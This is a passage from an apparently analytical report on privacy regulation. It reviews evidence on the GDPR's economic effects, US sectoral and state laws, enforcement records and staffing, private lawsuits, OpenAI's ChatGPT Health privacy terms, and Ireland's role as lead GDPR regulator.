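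By the end of 2018, vendor use and concentration had returned to their earlier levels, except in advertising, where there were 6% fewer vendor connections than before and concentration was about 6% higher. Johnson and colleagues had no control group, so they relied most on the first week, when little else could have changed. Vendor use had been growing for more than a decade, so even after returning to its old level, it may have been lower than it would have been without the law.

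Weak enforcement is a likely reason for the rebound. European regulators criticised the industry repeatedly but fined nobody over these practices until December 2020. Websites with few European users cut more vendors than those with mostly European users. The websites with few European users had little to gain from tracking them, but the maximum fine depends on worldwide revenue. Both findings concern penalties and enforcement, which a sectoral law could provide just as well.

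According to Johnson, several studies also report larger effects in countries whose regulators had a reputation for strictness. The studies base these reputations on a 2008 survey, in which Germany and Sweden ranked strictest and Bulgaria and Greece laxest. The cloud-computing results also suggest larger effects where regulators were seen as stricter, but they are too imprecise to confirm it.

### Small firms and innovation

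*A Report Card on the Impact of Europe's Privacy Regulation* (Yun, 2024) summarises 31 studies and concludes, much as Johnson does, that privacy improved modestly while investment and innovation fell and concentration rose. The two reviews cover many of the same papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem. Some of these were still working papers, and Yun mentions the objections to the app study only in a footnote.

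The reviews agree most clearly that small firms fared worse than large ones. For example, small online shops recorded a 17% fall in revenue and large ones an 8% fall, apparently because smaller sites had more trouble getting consent. However, in a German survey, larger firms were more likely to say that data protection rules had complicated their innovation, and one study of web traffic found losses at both the smallest and the largest sites but not at medium-sized ones.

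Broad coverage adds to the burden on small firms, but a comprehensive law can exempt many of them, as most of the American state laws do. The studies therefore support lighter duties for small firms more clearly than they support a return to sectoral law.

The evidence on innovation is thinner. Martin and von Grafenstein expected to find small effects and concluded that the GDPR does significant harm, though most of the measured effects they report are small. Up to 2020, German firms produced no less innovation in total. Sales of products new to the market fell by 0.9%, while sales of products new only to the firm rose by 1.8%. The more negative figures come from Bitkom, a digital industry association. In 2019, 14% of firms said the GDPR had stopped an innovation project in the past year, and at least 56% have said so every year since 2020. A jump that large may partly reflect how Bitkom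 asked the question.

One part of their review bears on how laws are designed. About 80% of German companies had not fully implemented the GDPR after six years, and a similar share named legal uncertainty as a major problem. Schwartz and Ohm predicted this kind of trouble for laws written in general terms. A Scandinavian medical consortium reported spending more time on GDPR compliance than on research during a three-year project.

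However, sector-specific rules can reduce research more than general ones. A study of research based on medical registries found that Finland's separate law on the reuse of health and social data reduced such research, while the GDPR had not. Martin and von Grafenstein, who co-wrote the review, disagree about the remedy. Martin would relax the GDPR's requirements, while von Grafenstein thinks its wording already allows most research and would focus on making its application more certain.

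### American rules, one state at a time

The GDPR took effect across the EU on a single day. American states adopt privacy rules at different times, which gives researchers many smaller experiments and better control groups. Debates about the GDPR often leave out research on these state rules, although much of it concerns sectoral law.

Sector-specific privacy laws, like comprehensive ones, can evidently slow the adoption of technology. Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker (2009) found that hospitals were about 24% less likely to adopt electronic medical records in states that restricted what hospitals could disclose about patients. These records are more useful when hospitals can exchange them, and the laws made that harder. In later work, Miller and Tucker linked electronic records to fewer deaths among newborns, so slower adoption may have led to more deaths.

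Idris Adjerid and colleagues (2016) found a more encouraging result for health information exchanges, the networks through which hospitals and doctors share records. Privacy rules alone tended to hinder the exchanges. But among states that offered incentives to build them, only those that also required patients' consent saw a net increase in working exchanges. Consent rules may have reassured patients and settled disputes that would otherwise have stalled the projects.

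Miller and Tucker found a similar contrast in genetic testing. Laws that let patients control who else saw their results encouraged testing, while laws that required a warning about privacy risks before the test discouraged it. Both kinds of law protect privacy in the same field, so "strictness" is too crude a description of what a law does.

Some counties in the San Francisco Bay Area went beyond GLBA's opt-out rule and required opt-in consent for sharing financial data. Jin-Hyuk Kim and Liad Wagman (2015) compared these counties with their neighbours. Lenders in the opt-in counties rejected fewer mortgage applications, and the counties later had more foreclosures. Kim and Wagman argue that a lender who can sell what it learns about applicants has more reason to examine them carefully. The explanation is ingenious, but the evidence comes from a handful of counties during an extraordinary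 housing boom and crash.

One of the few estimates of a benefit to people comes from research on data breach notification laws. Sasha Romanosky and colleagues (2011) used the staggered adoption of these laws across the states and found that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by 6.1%. Unlike HIPAA, the laws cover businesses in most industries, but they impose only one main duty, far fewer than the GDPR does. The result suggests that a broad, simple rule can do some good, but it doesn't show whether separate breach laws for each industry would have done less.

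The clearest recent natural experiment followed a COPPA case in which Google agreed, in September 2019, to pay $170 million to settle allegations that YouTube had collected children's data without their parents' consent. From January 2020 YouTube stopped personalising advertisements and other features on videos made for children. Garrett Johnson and colleagues compared children's channels with other popular American channels and found that the children's channels produced 13% less content and lost 22% of their views. The largest children's channels gained a greater share of the remaining content and views.

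A sectoral law thus had some of the same side effects as the GDPR, including concentration. The effect lasted longer than the fall in tracking vendors, probably because YouTube changed its own system and individual channels could not ignore the new rules. The study measured videos and views but not what children gained from less tracking.

Causal research on the comprehensive state privacy laws has concentrated on California. Martin and von Grafenstein describe a study of companies that make voice-controlled AI products. After California passed its law, which restricts trade in data, customer satisfaction and financial results improved more at companies with large stores of their own data than at the others, which again favours established firms.

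California comes closest to a direct test of the two designs, because in 2020 it added a broad law to its existing sectoral ones. But that law also introduced new rights and penalties, which makes the effect of wider coverage hard to isolate. The newer state laws are even harder to study because many companies apply one policy across the country, so states without such laws are not a clean control group. The small differences between websites seen from Ohio and from California also suggest that there may be little effect to find.

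### Projected costs and unmeasured benefits

Claims about what privacy law costs often rely on projections rather than experiments. Before the GDPR took effect, IAPP extrapolated from a survey to estimate what the world's 500 largest companies would spend on compliance. In 2019, consultants to California's attorney general made a similar projection for the state's law. The widely quoted figure for the cost of fifty different state laws comes from ITIF, which favours preemption.

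| Estimate | Producer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| $7.8 billion for the world's 500 largest companies to comply with the GDPR | IAPP, 2017 | Survey answers, scaled up |
| €18.1 billion a year for EU firms in the industries studied | Demirer and colleagues | Recorded cloud use and an economic model |
| $55 billion in initial costs for California's law | Consultants to the state's attorney general, 2019 | Assumed costs of $50,000 to $2 million per firm, depending on size |
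| More than $1 trillion over ten years for fifty state laws | ITIF, 2022 | Assumption that every state passes its own law |

An estimate can be right even if its source has an interest in the answer, and California's officials had no obvious reason to exaggerate. But the trillion-dollar figure depends heavily on how much each additional law costs a company that already complies with several others. Many state laws share definitions and consumer rights, so complying with the twentieth should cost far less than complying with the first. Records of what companies spent as the number of laws rose from one to 23 would be better evidence than another projection. Yun writes that American privacy rules have harmful effects like the GDPR's, but cites only a collection of cost estimates, which can't show harm to competition or innovation.

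The GDPR's benefits are harder to measure in money. Before it took effect, researchers asked Polish university students what they would pay for four of its rights, and the answers came to €6.50 per person per month. At that rate, the rights would be worth about €35 billion a year to the EU's roughly 450 million people, nearly twice the cost that Demirer and colleagues estimated. The comparison proves very little, because students answering a hypothetical question may not represent Europeans, and the cost estimate omits fixed costs and multinational firms. But it does mean that the studies of lost profits and investment, even if all correct, cannot establish that the GDPR did more harm than good.

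## Enforcement records: cases, fines and staff

The Polish students who put a price on their GDPR rights presumably assumed that companies would respect those rights. How far companies do so depends partly on who can punish violations and how often they do it. Regulators publish many enforcement figures, but each regulator counts differently.

Most of the American figures below are official. The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Annual Report to Congress on HIPAA Privacy, Security, and Breach Notification Rule* covers cases in 2024. The office's staff figures come from a trade article, The HIPAA Journal's *HHS Announces Restructuring of Office for Civil Rights*. The FTC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* breaks down its work. The *Annual Report 2025* from CalPrivacy, California's privacy agency, lists its main fines. *Enforcement Update*, by the agency's head of enforcement,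 Macko (2026), gives a combined count of its cases and the state attorney general's.

For Europe, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) surveys the authorities' fines every year, and Yu and colleagues report the number of fines for one common violation. The complaint count comes from Lancieri's ProMarket article, written while Congress was debating the 2022 privacy bill.

| Enforcer | Complaints | Cases | Fines and settlements | Staff and budget | Source |
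|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHS Office for Civil Rights (HIPAA) | 30,256 (2024) | 22 ending in payment (2024) | $9.9 million (2024) | 116 staff, shared with civil rights work (May 2026) | HHS Office for Civil Rights; The HIPAA Journal |
| FTC | No separate privacy count | 14 judgments with civil penalties, on all subjects (fiscal 2025) | Just over $1 billion, nearly all from one subscription case (fiscal 2025) | 71 privacy staff, $17.8 million (fiscal 2026 baseline) | FTC |
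| CalPrivacy | 12,546 (July 2023 to March 2026) | About a dozen under the Delete Act (to May 2026) | About $2.3 million in three main cases (2025) | 54 posts, $15.8 million (2025) | CalPrivacy; Macko |
| CalPrivacy and California's attorney general together | Not given | About a dozen under the comprehensive law (2022 to May 2026) | No total given | Not given | Macko |
| European authorities | About 275,000 (2016 to 2019) | 833 fines for lacking a legal basis (to March 2026) | About €1.2 billion (2025) | Separate national budgets | ProMarket; Yu and colleagues; DLA Piper |

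Fines under the GDPR, Europe's comprehensive privacy law, total more than a hundred times those under HIPAA. But HIPAA covers one industry in one country, and the two systems turn violations into penalties very differently, so the totals alone don't show which law is better enforced.

### What happens to a HIPAA complaint

The health department's office first checks whether a complaint concerns an organisation that HIPAA binds, describes something HIPAA forbids, and arrived within 180 days. In 2024 it closed 62% of complaints without going further and resolved another 33% by sending the organisation advice. It investigated the remaining 1,370, and about half of those investigations led the organisation to correct something. In nearly all the others, the office found too little evidence of a violation.

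The office also reviews every reported breach that affects 500 people or more. These reports accounted for 663 of the 730 reviews it opened in 2024.

If the office finds wilful neglect or a serious failure, it usually offers a settlement. The organisation pays part of the possible penalty and follows a correction plan, which the office may monitor for up to three years. If talks fail, the office proposes a formal penalty, and the organisation can ask for a hearing.

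Nine of the 28,228 complaints closed in 2024 ended in a payment, or about one in 3,100. Thirteen of the 797 reviews did, or about one in 61. A hospital was therefore more likely to pay after reporting its own breach than after a patient complained. This is some evidence for Lancieri's point that enforcement concentrates on the violations people can see.

Payments can also come very late. In May 2017 the office received a complaint about a ransomware attack on Cascade Eye and Skin Centers, which had exposed the records of 291,000 people. The company settled for $2.5 million in June 2024. Lopez's *OCR Imposes $1,165,000 in HIPAA Penalties on Four Covered Entities* describes four other ransomware cases, in which the payments came to less than $3 per person affected.

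A 2009 law requires the office to carry out periodic audits, which could find violations that nobody has reported. The office started none in 2024 because it lacked the money. It mostly waits for complaints and breach reports, although a specialised regulator is supposed to notice problems early.

Most of the office's work does not result in fines. It obtained corrective action in more than 1,300 cases in 2024, and some of those changes may have protected patients better than a fine would have. According to HHS's *Enforcement Highlights*, the office received 374,321 complaints from 2003 to October 2024 and obtained payments in 152 cases, worth a total of $144.9 million. It judged about 69% of closed cases ineligible for enforcement. Some of those complaints concerned companies outside HIPAA, but HHS does not separate them from late or mistaken ones, so the figure can't be used to measure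 the gap in HIPAA's coverage.

### The FTC's general power and its narrow ones

When a company breaks a privacy promise, the FTC normally relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act. It investigates, issues a complaint and usually negotiates an order that binds the company for 20 years. The company pays no fine at this stage. If it later breaks the order, the government can ask a federal court for a penalty of more than $50,000 per violation. Facebook's $5 billion penalty in 2019 was possible because the company was already under an order from 2012.

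The FTC can seek a penalty for a first offence if the company has broken a specific statute or rule that carries penalties, such as COPPA. In fiscal 2025, Disney agreed to pay $10 million under COPPA over children's data collected through its YouTube videos. The same year, the web host GoDaddy settled allegations that it had misled customers about security before several data breaches. It accepted an order but paid no fine.

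For decades the FTC sought refunds for customers directly in federal court under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a case about a payday lender, the Supreme Court unanimously held that this section allows only injunctions. The FTC can still sue for refunds when a company breaks a rule. Otherwise it must first win an administrative case and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Companies can also agree to refunds in a settlement, as BetterHelp later did. The ruling probably hurt fraud cases more than privacy cases, since people whose data is misused have often lost no money.

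So within one agency, the narrow laws carry stronger penalties than the broad one, the opposite of what the comparison between HIPAA and the GDPR suggests.

The FTC's billion-dollar total for 2025 is almost useless as a measure of privacy enforcement. It includes a $1 billion penalty that Amazon agreed to pay for enrolling people in Prime without their consent and making it hard to cancel. The agency counted the penalty in fiscal 2025, though the money was due to reach the Treasury in 2026. In a children's privacy case against the toy maker Apitor, the FTC announced a $500,000 penalty but suspended it because the company could not pay.

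### California's small fines

CalPrivacy can fine a company, even for a first offence, up to about $2,700 per violation of the state's comprehensive law, or about $8,000 if the violation is intentional or involves a child under 16. Most companies settle. Otherwise, the case goes to an administrative hearing and the agency's board decides. The attorney general enforces the same law by suing in court.

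The clothing retailer Todd Snyder paid $345,000, partly for failing to check that its opt-out system worked. Honda paid $632,000, partly for demanding too much information from people who wanted to use their rights. Tractor Supply, a chain of rural shops, paid $1.35 million in a case that began with one customer's complaint. More recently, PlayOn Sports paid $1.1 million over its notices and opt-outs. JD Supra's *CalPrivacy Fines PlayOn Sports $1.1M for CCPA Opt-Out and Notice Violations* points out that a regulator can easily test a website's tracking from outside. Checking what a company does with data already on its servers would be much harder.

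The fines on data brokers are smaller still. In September 2026, CalPrivacy (2026) announced a $36,400 fine on SalesIntel Research, which offers more than 200 million professional contacts, for registering late. The Delete Act sets the fine at $200 a day, so this one covers 182 days. A fine of this size may persuade a broker to register on time, but it is unlikely to change how a company with that many contacts does business.

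### European fines and the appeals that follow

Under the GDPR, an authority can fine a company without an earlier order against it. The authority opens a case after a complaint, a breach report or its own inquiries, hears the company's defence, and decides whether to issue a warning, an order, a fine or some combination. In setting the fine, it must consider, among other things, how serious the violation was, how long it lasted and whether it was deliberate. In most countries the authority imposes the fine itself, though in Denmark a court normally does. In cross-border cases, the lead authority must first show its draft decision to the other authorities involved.

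The company can then appeal to a national court, which may reduce or cancel the fine. In 2019 Germany's federal authority fined the telecoms company 1&1 €9.55 million because callers could obtain customers' details by giving little more than a name and date of birth. A year later, a court in Bonn reduced the fine to €900,000. Amazon appealed a €746 million fine issued in Luxembourg in July 2021, and the first court did not rule until March 2025. Totals of announced fines can therefore include money that governments will collect only years later or never.

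A few cases also make up most of the total. A €530 million fine on TikTok accounted for about 44% of the 2025 total, according to TechCentral.ie's *European GDPR fines totalled approximately €1.2bn in 2025* (2026). DLA Piper (2025) counted €5.88 billion in fines from 2018 to January 2025. Ireland, where many technology companies have their European head offices, issued €3.5 billion of that. The yearly total depends mostly on when a few large investigations end, so a rise or fall is weak evidence about enforcement against ordinary companies.

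Nearly identical comprehensive laws can apparently produce very different amounts of enforcement. Britain kept nearly all of the GDPR's text after leaving the EU, but Decision Marketing's *ICO inaction exposed again as EU GDPR fines top €7bn* puts British fines since 2018 at £65 million, against more than €7.1 billion in the EU. Part of the difference arises because other countries' authorities led the biggest cases while Britain was still a member, but this is unlikely to explain all of it.

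### How many people do the work

The FTC has 71 privacy staff for a country of about 340 million people, or one for every 4.8 million. CalPrivacy has one post for every 730,000 Californians. France's authority, the CNIL, has close to 300 staff, or roughly one for every 230,000 people. In 2024 the CNIL received about 17,800 complaints and imposed 87 sanctions totaling about €55 million. It issued most of these sanctions through a simplified procedure that limits fines to €20,000.

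These ratios exaggerate the American shortage a little. Banking agencies, HHS and the states also enforce privacy law, while the CNIL supervises police and other public bodies as well as companies. But even if everyone in the HHS office worked on privacy, that office and the FTC's privacy staff would total fewer than 200 people.

The HHS office handles complaints about discrimination and religious freedom as well as privacy. HHS's *FY 2027 Budget in Brief* reports that the office's investigators fell from 111 in 2010 to 60 in 2022, when the department received a record 51,788 complaints. The backlog more than tripled from 6,532 cases at the end of fiscal 2024 to 21,936 a year later, although HHS describes these as civil rights cases and does not say how many concern HIPAA. The budget would raise the office's staff from 116 to 144.

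The FTC's total staff also fell, from 1,292 in 2024 to 1,225 in 2025, according to the agency's funding history, and Congress cut its funding for 2026 by about 10%. CalPrivacy grew from about 40 employees to 54 posts in 2025, but it has to apply one law to most of California's economy, which is the world's fourth-largest.

European data protection authorities have more staff but also a much larger workload. Lancieri wrote that they had about 100,000 unresolved complaints by 2019. Within 18 months they had sent one another around 2,500 requests for cooperation, as many as Europe's competition authorities had sent in more than 14 years. Theory predicts this workload problem under a comprehensive law, because almost every company holds personal data.

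Governments could probably afford to enforce privacy law better. *Achieving Privacy* (Chander, Abraham and colleagues, 2021), written for the World Bank, compared national enforcement budgets and concluded that privacy law may be costly for companies but is not too expensive for governments to enforce. A small agency can also make companies fear it more than its size would suggest. According to Bloomberg Law's *California Privacy Leader's Goal* (2026), Macko dislikes announcing priorities because he wants every company to feel at risk.

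### Private lawsuits as a third enforcer

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, passed in 2008, requires companies to notify people in writing and get a written release before collecting their fingerprints, face scans or similar data. Anyone whose rights are violated can sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was intentional or reckless, plus legal fees. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), about a theme park that took a teenager's thumbprint for a season pass, the state's supreme court held that a person can sue without proving any harm beyond the violation itself.

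Those fixed sums deal with two of the obstacles Lancieri describes. A claimant doesn't have to put a value on a lost fingerprint, and a lawyer can afford to take the case because thousands of identical claims add up. In 2021 a judge approved a $650 million settlement between Facebook and its Illinois users over its use of face recognition to suggest whom to tag in photographs. About 1.6 million people received roughly $400 each, and the lawyers received $97.5 million. The settlement was about 280 times the total of CalPrivacy's three main fines of 2025.

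Comprehensive state privacy laws leave enforcement to officials, except for California's narrow right to sue over data breaches. One narrow state law has cost companies far more than broader laws have, so the claim that broad laws are better enforced looks wrong in the United States.

Large payments can seem out of proportion to the violation. In 2023 the Illinois court held that each scan could count as a separate violation. The hamburger chain White Castle, whose workers scanned their fingerprints to use its computers, estimated that it might owe $17 billion. In 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery. Even a sympathetic observer could doubt that a missing consent form for a workplace scanner deserved so much more punishment than the alleged security failings at Cascade, where a ransomware attack compromised 291,000 people's records.

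The Illinois law also has a sectoral exemption, for financial institutions covered by GLBA. Federal judges have dismissed claims against universities under this exemption because the schools handle student loans. A student might therefore be unable to sue her university for scanning her face, although she could sue a theme park for doing the same.

High penalties and a determined public official can also produce large payments under narrow laws, without private suits. Texas has had a biometric law since 2009 that only its attorney general can enforce, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The law went unused for 13 years, until the state sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, in 2022 over much the same photo-tagging feature that private lawyers had challenged in Illinois. Meta settled for $1.4 billion in 2024.

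Narrow laws with neither feature do badly. The main penalty under FERPA, the student privacy law, is the loss of all federal funding. As far as is known, the Department of Education has never imposed it, probably because it would hurt the students whose privacy the law protects. HIPAA gives patients no right to sue, but they have sued hospitals under other laws. In one such case, Advocate Aurora Health agreed to pay about $12.2 million after its website trackers exposed the data of 3 million patients. That is more than HHS obtained from all its HIPAA cases in 2024.

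European law allows private claims, and DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) treats compensation as a growing risk for companies. The sums are usually small. In 2024 Germany's highest civil court held, in a case about Facebook users, that losing control of one's data is harm in itself, but it suggested compensation of only about €100. Without a fixed minimum like the one in Illinois, few people would sue over that amount unless an organisation could pool their claims.

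### What a low number can mean

Facebook's photo tagging also shows why fines are a poor measure of compliance. The company turned the feature off for Europeans in 2012, after an audit by the Irish authority under the GDPR's predecessor. It paid no fine, because the authority had no power to impose one. Users in Illinois and Texas had the feature until Facebook shut down face recognition in 2021. A table of penalties would show more than $2 billion for the two states and nothing for Europe, even though Facebook turned the feature off there nine years earlier.

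A low number of cases or fines can therefore mean either that a law is working or that regulators are neglecting it, and official records alone rarely show which. An independent measure of violations would help, and California's data brokers are one of the few groups for which both official records and such a measure exist.

Gueorguieva and colleagues estimated that 37% of California's registered data brokers, or about 190 companies, demanded identity checks that the rules forbid. In August 2026 CalPrivacy fined a broker $116,490, partly for requiring people to provide part of their Social Security number before they could opt out. Orrick's *CalPrivacy fines data broker for alleged opt-out and registration violations* (2026) reports that this was the agency's first decision against a broker under the comprehensive law. More may follow, since CalPrivacy has hundreds of investigations open.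 But the small number of cases clearly did not reflect good behaviour by these companies, even though California has a broad law, a dedicated regulator and a public list of brokers to inspect.

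## Cases of firms choosing their regime

California's data brokers neglected many of their duties and rarely faced penalties. Other companies reduce their duties lawfully, by moving themselves under a different law or regulator. They can do this by changing how they design a product, where they put their head office, or which company signs the contract with users. In each case, it matters whether the company changed how it treated people's data or only its legal position.

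### One chatbot for patients, another for hospitals

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. Users could connect their medical records and fitness apps so that ChatGPT could use the data to explain test results or help them prepare for an appointment. More than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026). A partner company, b.well, fetches the records from American hospitals.

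OpenAI sells AI tools to hospitals, including Cedars-Sinai and Boston Children's (MedCity News, *Privacy Expectations in Consumer AI Tools*, 2026). A hospital can sign a business associate agreement with OpenAI, which makes the company answerable to HHS for patient data. Consumers get no such agreement, so HIPAA can protect a blood test result that a doctor enters into one OpenAI product but not the same result when the patient enters it into another.

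Critics objected within days. Sara Geoghegan of EPIC told The Record's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* that connecting records would strip them of HIPAA protection, and that OpenAI could change its terms at any time. Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology, another advocacy group, worried that OpenAI's move into advertising would give it a reason to use the data, and asked how the company would handle police requests. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* added that litigants might obtain health conversations by subpoena, as news organisations suing OpenAI over copyright had already obtained millions of ChatGPT logs. Hospital records carry a similar risk, since HIPAA lets hospitals hand them over under a court order.

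OpenAI responded at launch with safeguards. It kept Health conversations in a separate space with extra encryption, barred ordinary chats from drawing on them, and promised not to train its foundation models on them. Those terms changed during the year.

| Date in 2026 | Where ChatGPT can use connected records | Whether OpenAI can use conversations that draw on them to improve its models |
|---|---|---|
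| 7 January | Only in the separate Health space | No |
| 23 July | In any conversation, after asking permission by default | No, whatever the user's settings |
| September | In any conversation; new connections follow the user's general permission setting, which by default allows "low-risk actions" | No, whatever the user's settings |
| 19 November (present terms) | As in September | Yes, unless the user's settings forbid it |

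OpenAI made the July change because more than 70% of health conversations were taking place outside the separate space, so people were missing the benefit of their connected records, as *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) explains. The November change, in OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), matters more for privacy. OpenAI still does not train its foundation models on the synced records themselves, use them to target advertisements, or sell them. But a conversation about a blood test will usually contain the result, so protecting the record while using the conversation gives less protection than it seems to. Users can opt out of this use in their settings, whereas the July promise applied to everyone by default.

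Geoghegan warned that the terms could change, and within eleven months they did. A hospital's contractor generally could not make the same change on its own, because HIPAA limits it to the uses that the law and its contract allow.

The law firm Epstein Becker Green lists the FTC Act, the FTC's breach notification rule and California's privacy law as still applying. The FTC has also argued since 2004 that a company acts unfairly if it applies looser terms, without consent, to data it collected under stricter ones. That argument could become relevant because OpenAI's notice has no separate rule for conversations from before 19 November.

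Jill DeGraff, head of regulatory affairs at OpenAI's records partner b.well Connected Health, argues in *With New Tech Comes Curiosity and Questions* that state privacy laws give people more control than HIPAA does, including a right to delete their data. The company has an obvious interest in this view, but it is partly right. HIPAA gives patients no general right to make a hospital erase a record, and OpenAI acknowledges in its notice that the health data laws of Washington and Nevada may cover some of what users provide. The argument is much weaker for patients in Ohio, which has no comprehensive privacy law.

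The reply to critics who call this arbitrage is that serving consumers directly is an ordinary business, and that the law itself makes hospitals send records to the apps patients choose. Under HHS guidance, parts of which a 2020 court order narrowed, hospitals must do this even if the app doesn't encrypt the records. The reply is persuasive, because ChatGPT was a consumer product that received a huge number of health questions long before it had a Health feature, and OpenAI would probably have built the feature even if HIPAA had never existed. By that test, the feature falls in a coverage gap and is not arbitrage. It would be arbitrage if a hospital steered its patients to the consumer version to avoid responsibility for their data, though HHS warns that a hospital can still be liable for an app that someone provides on its behalf.

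OpenAI's choice of countries is better evidence that rules influenced the product. At launch, ChatGPT Health was not available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. In *The health AI agent rush*, Christakis compared it with four products that Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Perplexity launched within the same three months. None operated as a HIPAA-covered entity, and none was available in Europe. Christakis attributes their absence from Europe to the connection of medical records, which raises questions under the GDPR's rules on health data, the EU's medical device law and probably the AI Act.

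As a result, Europeans kept asking ordinary chatbots about their health, under the GDPR but without the extra protections the companies had built for health conversations. Christakis argues that the companies could have offered those protections everywhere and added the medical records only where the law allowed. Nothing in European law seems to have prevented that, so the companies share responsibility for excluding Europeans.

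### How the one-stop-shop works

A company that serves Europeans can't escape the GDPR by choosing a product category, but it has some choice of regulator. Its lead authority is normally the regulator in the country where it has its central EU administration, unless another EU office decides how to use personal data.

If a woman in Madrid complains to the Spanish data protection authority about Instagram, it passes the complaint to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, because Instagram's owner, Meta, has its European head office in Dublin. The Irish authority investigates, hears from Meta and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. They have four weeks to object with reasons. If the Irish authority accepts an objection, it revises the draft and the others get two more weeks to object.

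If the Irish authority rejects the objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. The Board has a month to decide by a two-thirds majority and can take a second month in complex cases. If it can't reach two thirds by then, a simple majority is enough. The Irish authority must then issue a final decision that follows the Board's, which the company can appeal in the Irish courts. In an urgent case the Spanish authority could act alone, but only in Spain and for no more than three months.

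The lead authority has less power over the outcome of a case than critics sometimes suggest, because the other authorities can outvote it. It has much more power over the pace and scope, since the others cannot object to a draft that Ireland has not written and will struggle to add a violation that Ireland did not investigate.

### Why so many companies answer to Ireland

Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft, TikTok, LinkedIn and X all have their main European offices in Ireland. Several arrived long before the GDPR. Apple opened a factory in Cork in 1980, Google came to Dublin in 2003 and Meta, then called Facebook, followed in 2008. Ireland offered a low corporate tax rate, an English-speaking workforce and access to the EU market. These companies would almost certainly have gone there without any privacy law, so their location alone is poor evidence of regulatory arbitrage.

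Some firms came under Irish oversight during or after action by another country's regulator. France could issue its $57 million fine against Google in January 2019 because Google's Irish office did not yet make the relevant decisions about data. The day after the French decision, Google made its Irish company responsible for most European users' data, as it had announced the month before, without changing its products. TikTok set up its European head office in Ireland while the Dutch authority was investigating it. The Dutch authority fined the company €750,000 in 2021 for giving children a privacy statement only in English, and sent its other findings to the Irish authority. Italy's authority, which had temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023, passed its file to Ireland after OpenAI established itself there in 2024.

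All three companies changed their legal position with little visible change in what they did. But each would have had good reason to want one lead regulator, even a strict one. Clearview AI, an American company that built a face recognition database from photographs on the internet, has no EU office, so it has no lead regulator. Authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands have separately fined it a total of more than €90 million. Clearview denies that the GDPR applies to it, and the authorities have had trouble collecting. Outsiders cannot tell whether the move to Ireland was a search for leniency or for a single point of contact.

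### What happened in the large cases

The cases in which other authorities objected give some idea of how far Ireland's judgement differed from theirs.

| Case | What Ireland proposed | Final decision |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, failure to explain its use of data | A fine of €30–50 million | €225 million (2021) |
| Facebook, legal basis for personalised advertising | Accept Facebook's legal basis, with a fine of €28–36 million for poor explanations | Legal basis rejected; €210 million (decided December 2022) |
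| Facebook, transfers of data to the United States | Suspend the transfers, with no fine | Suspend the transfers; €1.2 billion (2023) |

In all three cases, the Board made Ireland go further than it had wanted to, and the increases were large. Facebook's advertising fine was almost six times the top of Ireland's proposed range.

The advertising case is also the best example of a company changing its legal position while carrying on much as before. Facebook relied on users' consent until the GDPR took effect in May 2018, when it began to treat personalised advertising as part of its contract with users, so that anyone who accepted the terms received it. The Austrian privacy group noyb complained the same day. After the decision against it more than four years later, Meta switched to a third justification, its "legitimate interests", and kept the advertising running. Norway's authority then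 used the urgent procedure to ban the practice there, and in October 2023 the Board extended the ban across the European Economic Area. That November, about five and a half years after the first complaint, Meta gave users a real, if expensive, way to refuse by letting them pay a monthly fee instead of consenting.

Ireland fined Meta a record €1.2 billion for transferring data to the United States and ordered it to suspend the transfers by October 2023. In July, before that deadline, the European Commission approved a new legal arrangement for such transfers, so Meta never had to stop.

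### Ireland's defence

The Irish authority has a reasonable case. Companies do not seem to be safe there, since it has issued well over half of all GDPR fines by value. It argues that large companies appeal almost everything, so an investigation that skips steps will fail in court. It also had to grow quickly, from about 30 staff in 2014 to more than 200 a decade later. Its recent work has been less contested than the disputes above suggest. No other authority objected to its draft decisions against LinkedIn in 2024 (€310 million) or TikTok in 2025 (€530 million).

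Statistics on Ireland's handling of cross-border cases vary with what is counted. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, reported in 2021 that 98% of the major cross-border cases referred to Ireland remained unresolved. The authority replied with the share of cross-border complaints it had concluded, which was about two thirds by the end of that year. Both figures can be true, because a complaint can end in a settlement with one user while an inquiry into the company's general practice continues. The second figure is more relevant to someone whose account the company wrongly refuses to delete, and the first to everyone else who uses the service.

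The defence is weaker on the substance of the early cases. On the advertising question, Ireland accepted an argument that the Board rejected, and the EU's Court of Justice later took a view much closer to the Board's. Ireland also challenged in court the Board's instruction to investigate Facebook's and Instagram's data use more widely, and lost in January 2025. That year the Irish government appointed a former Facebook lobbyist as one of the authority's three commissioners. Critics saw the appointment as evidence of capture. It proves little by itself, because people who understand these companies have often worked for them, but on Lancieri's account of capture such ties are worth watching.

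This suggests that companies' location affected how quickly and how severely regulators enforced the law against them. It does not show that Ireland's leniency attracted companies, since most were there before anyone could have observed it.

### What the new EU regulation changes

Each authority has had to follow its own country's procedure as well as the GDPR. These procedures differ, for example, on what a complaint must contain and when a complainant may see the file. The Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald explains in *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement* that these differences hindered the one-stop-shop in practice.

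The EU adopted common rules in November 2025, as Regulation 2025/2518. The rules set out what information a complaint must include and require an authority that receives a cross-border complaint to send it promptly to the lead authority. Authorities can close a complaint early if the violation has stopped, though the complainant can object, according to Mondaq's *Looking forward to GDPR enforcement*. The lead authority must tell the other authorities about the main issues at an early stage, which should make it harder for the lead authority to decide the scope of a case alone. An investigation should normally take no more than 15 months, with up to 12 more for the most complex cases.

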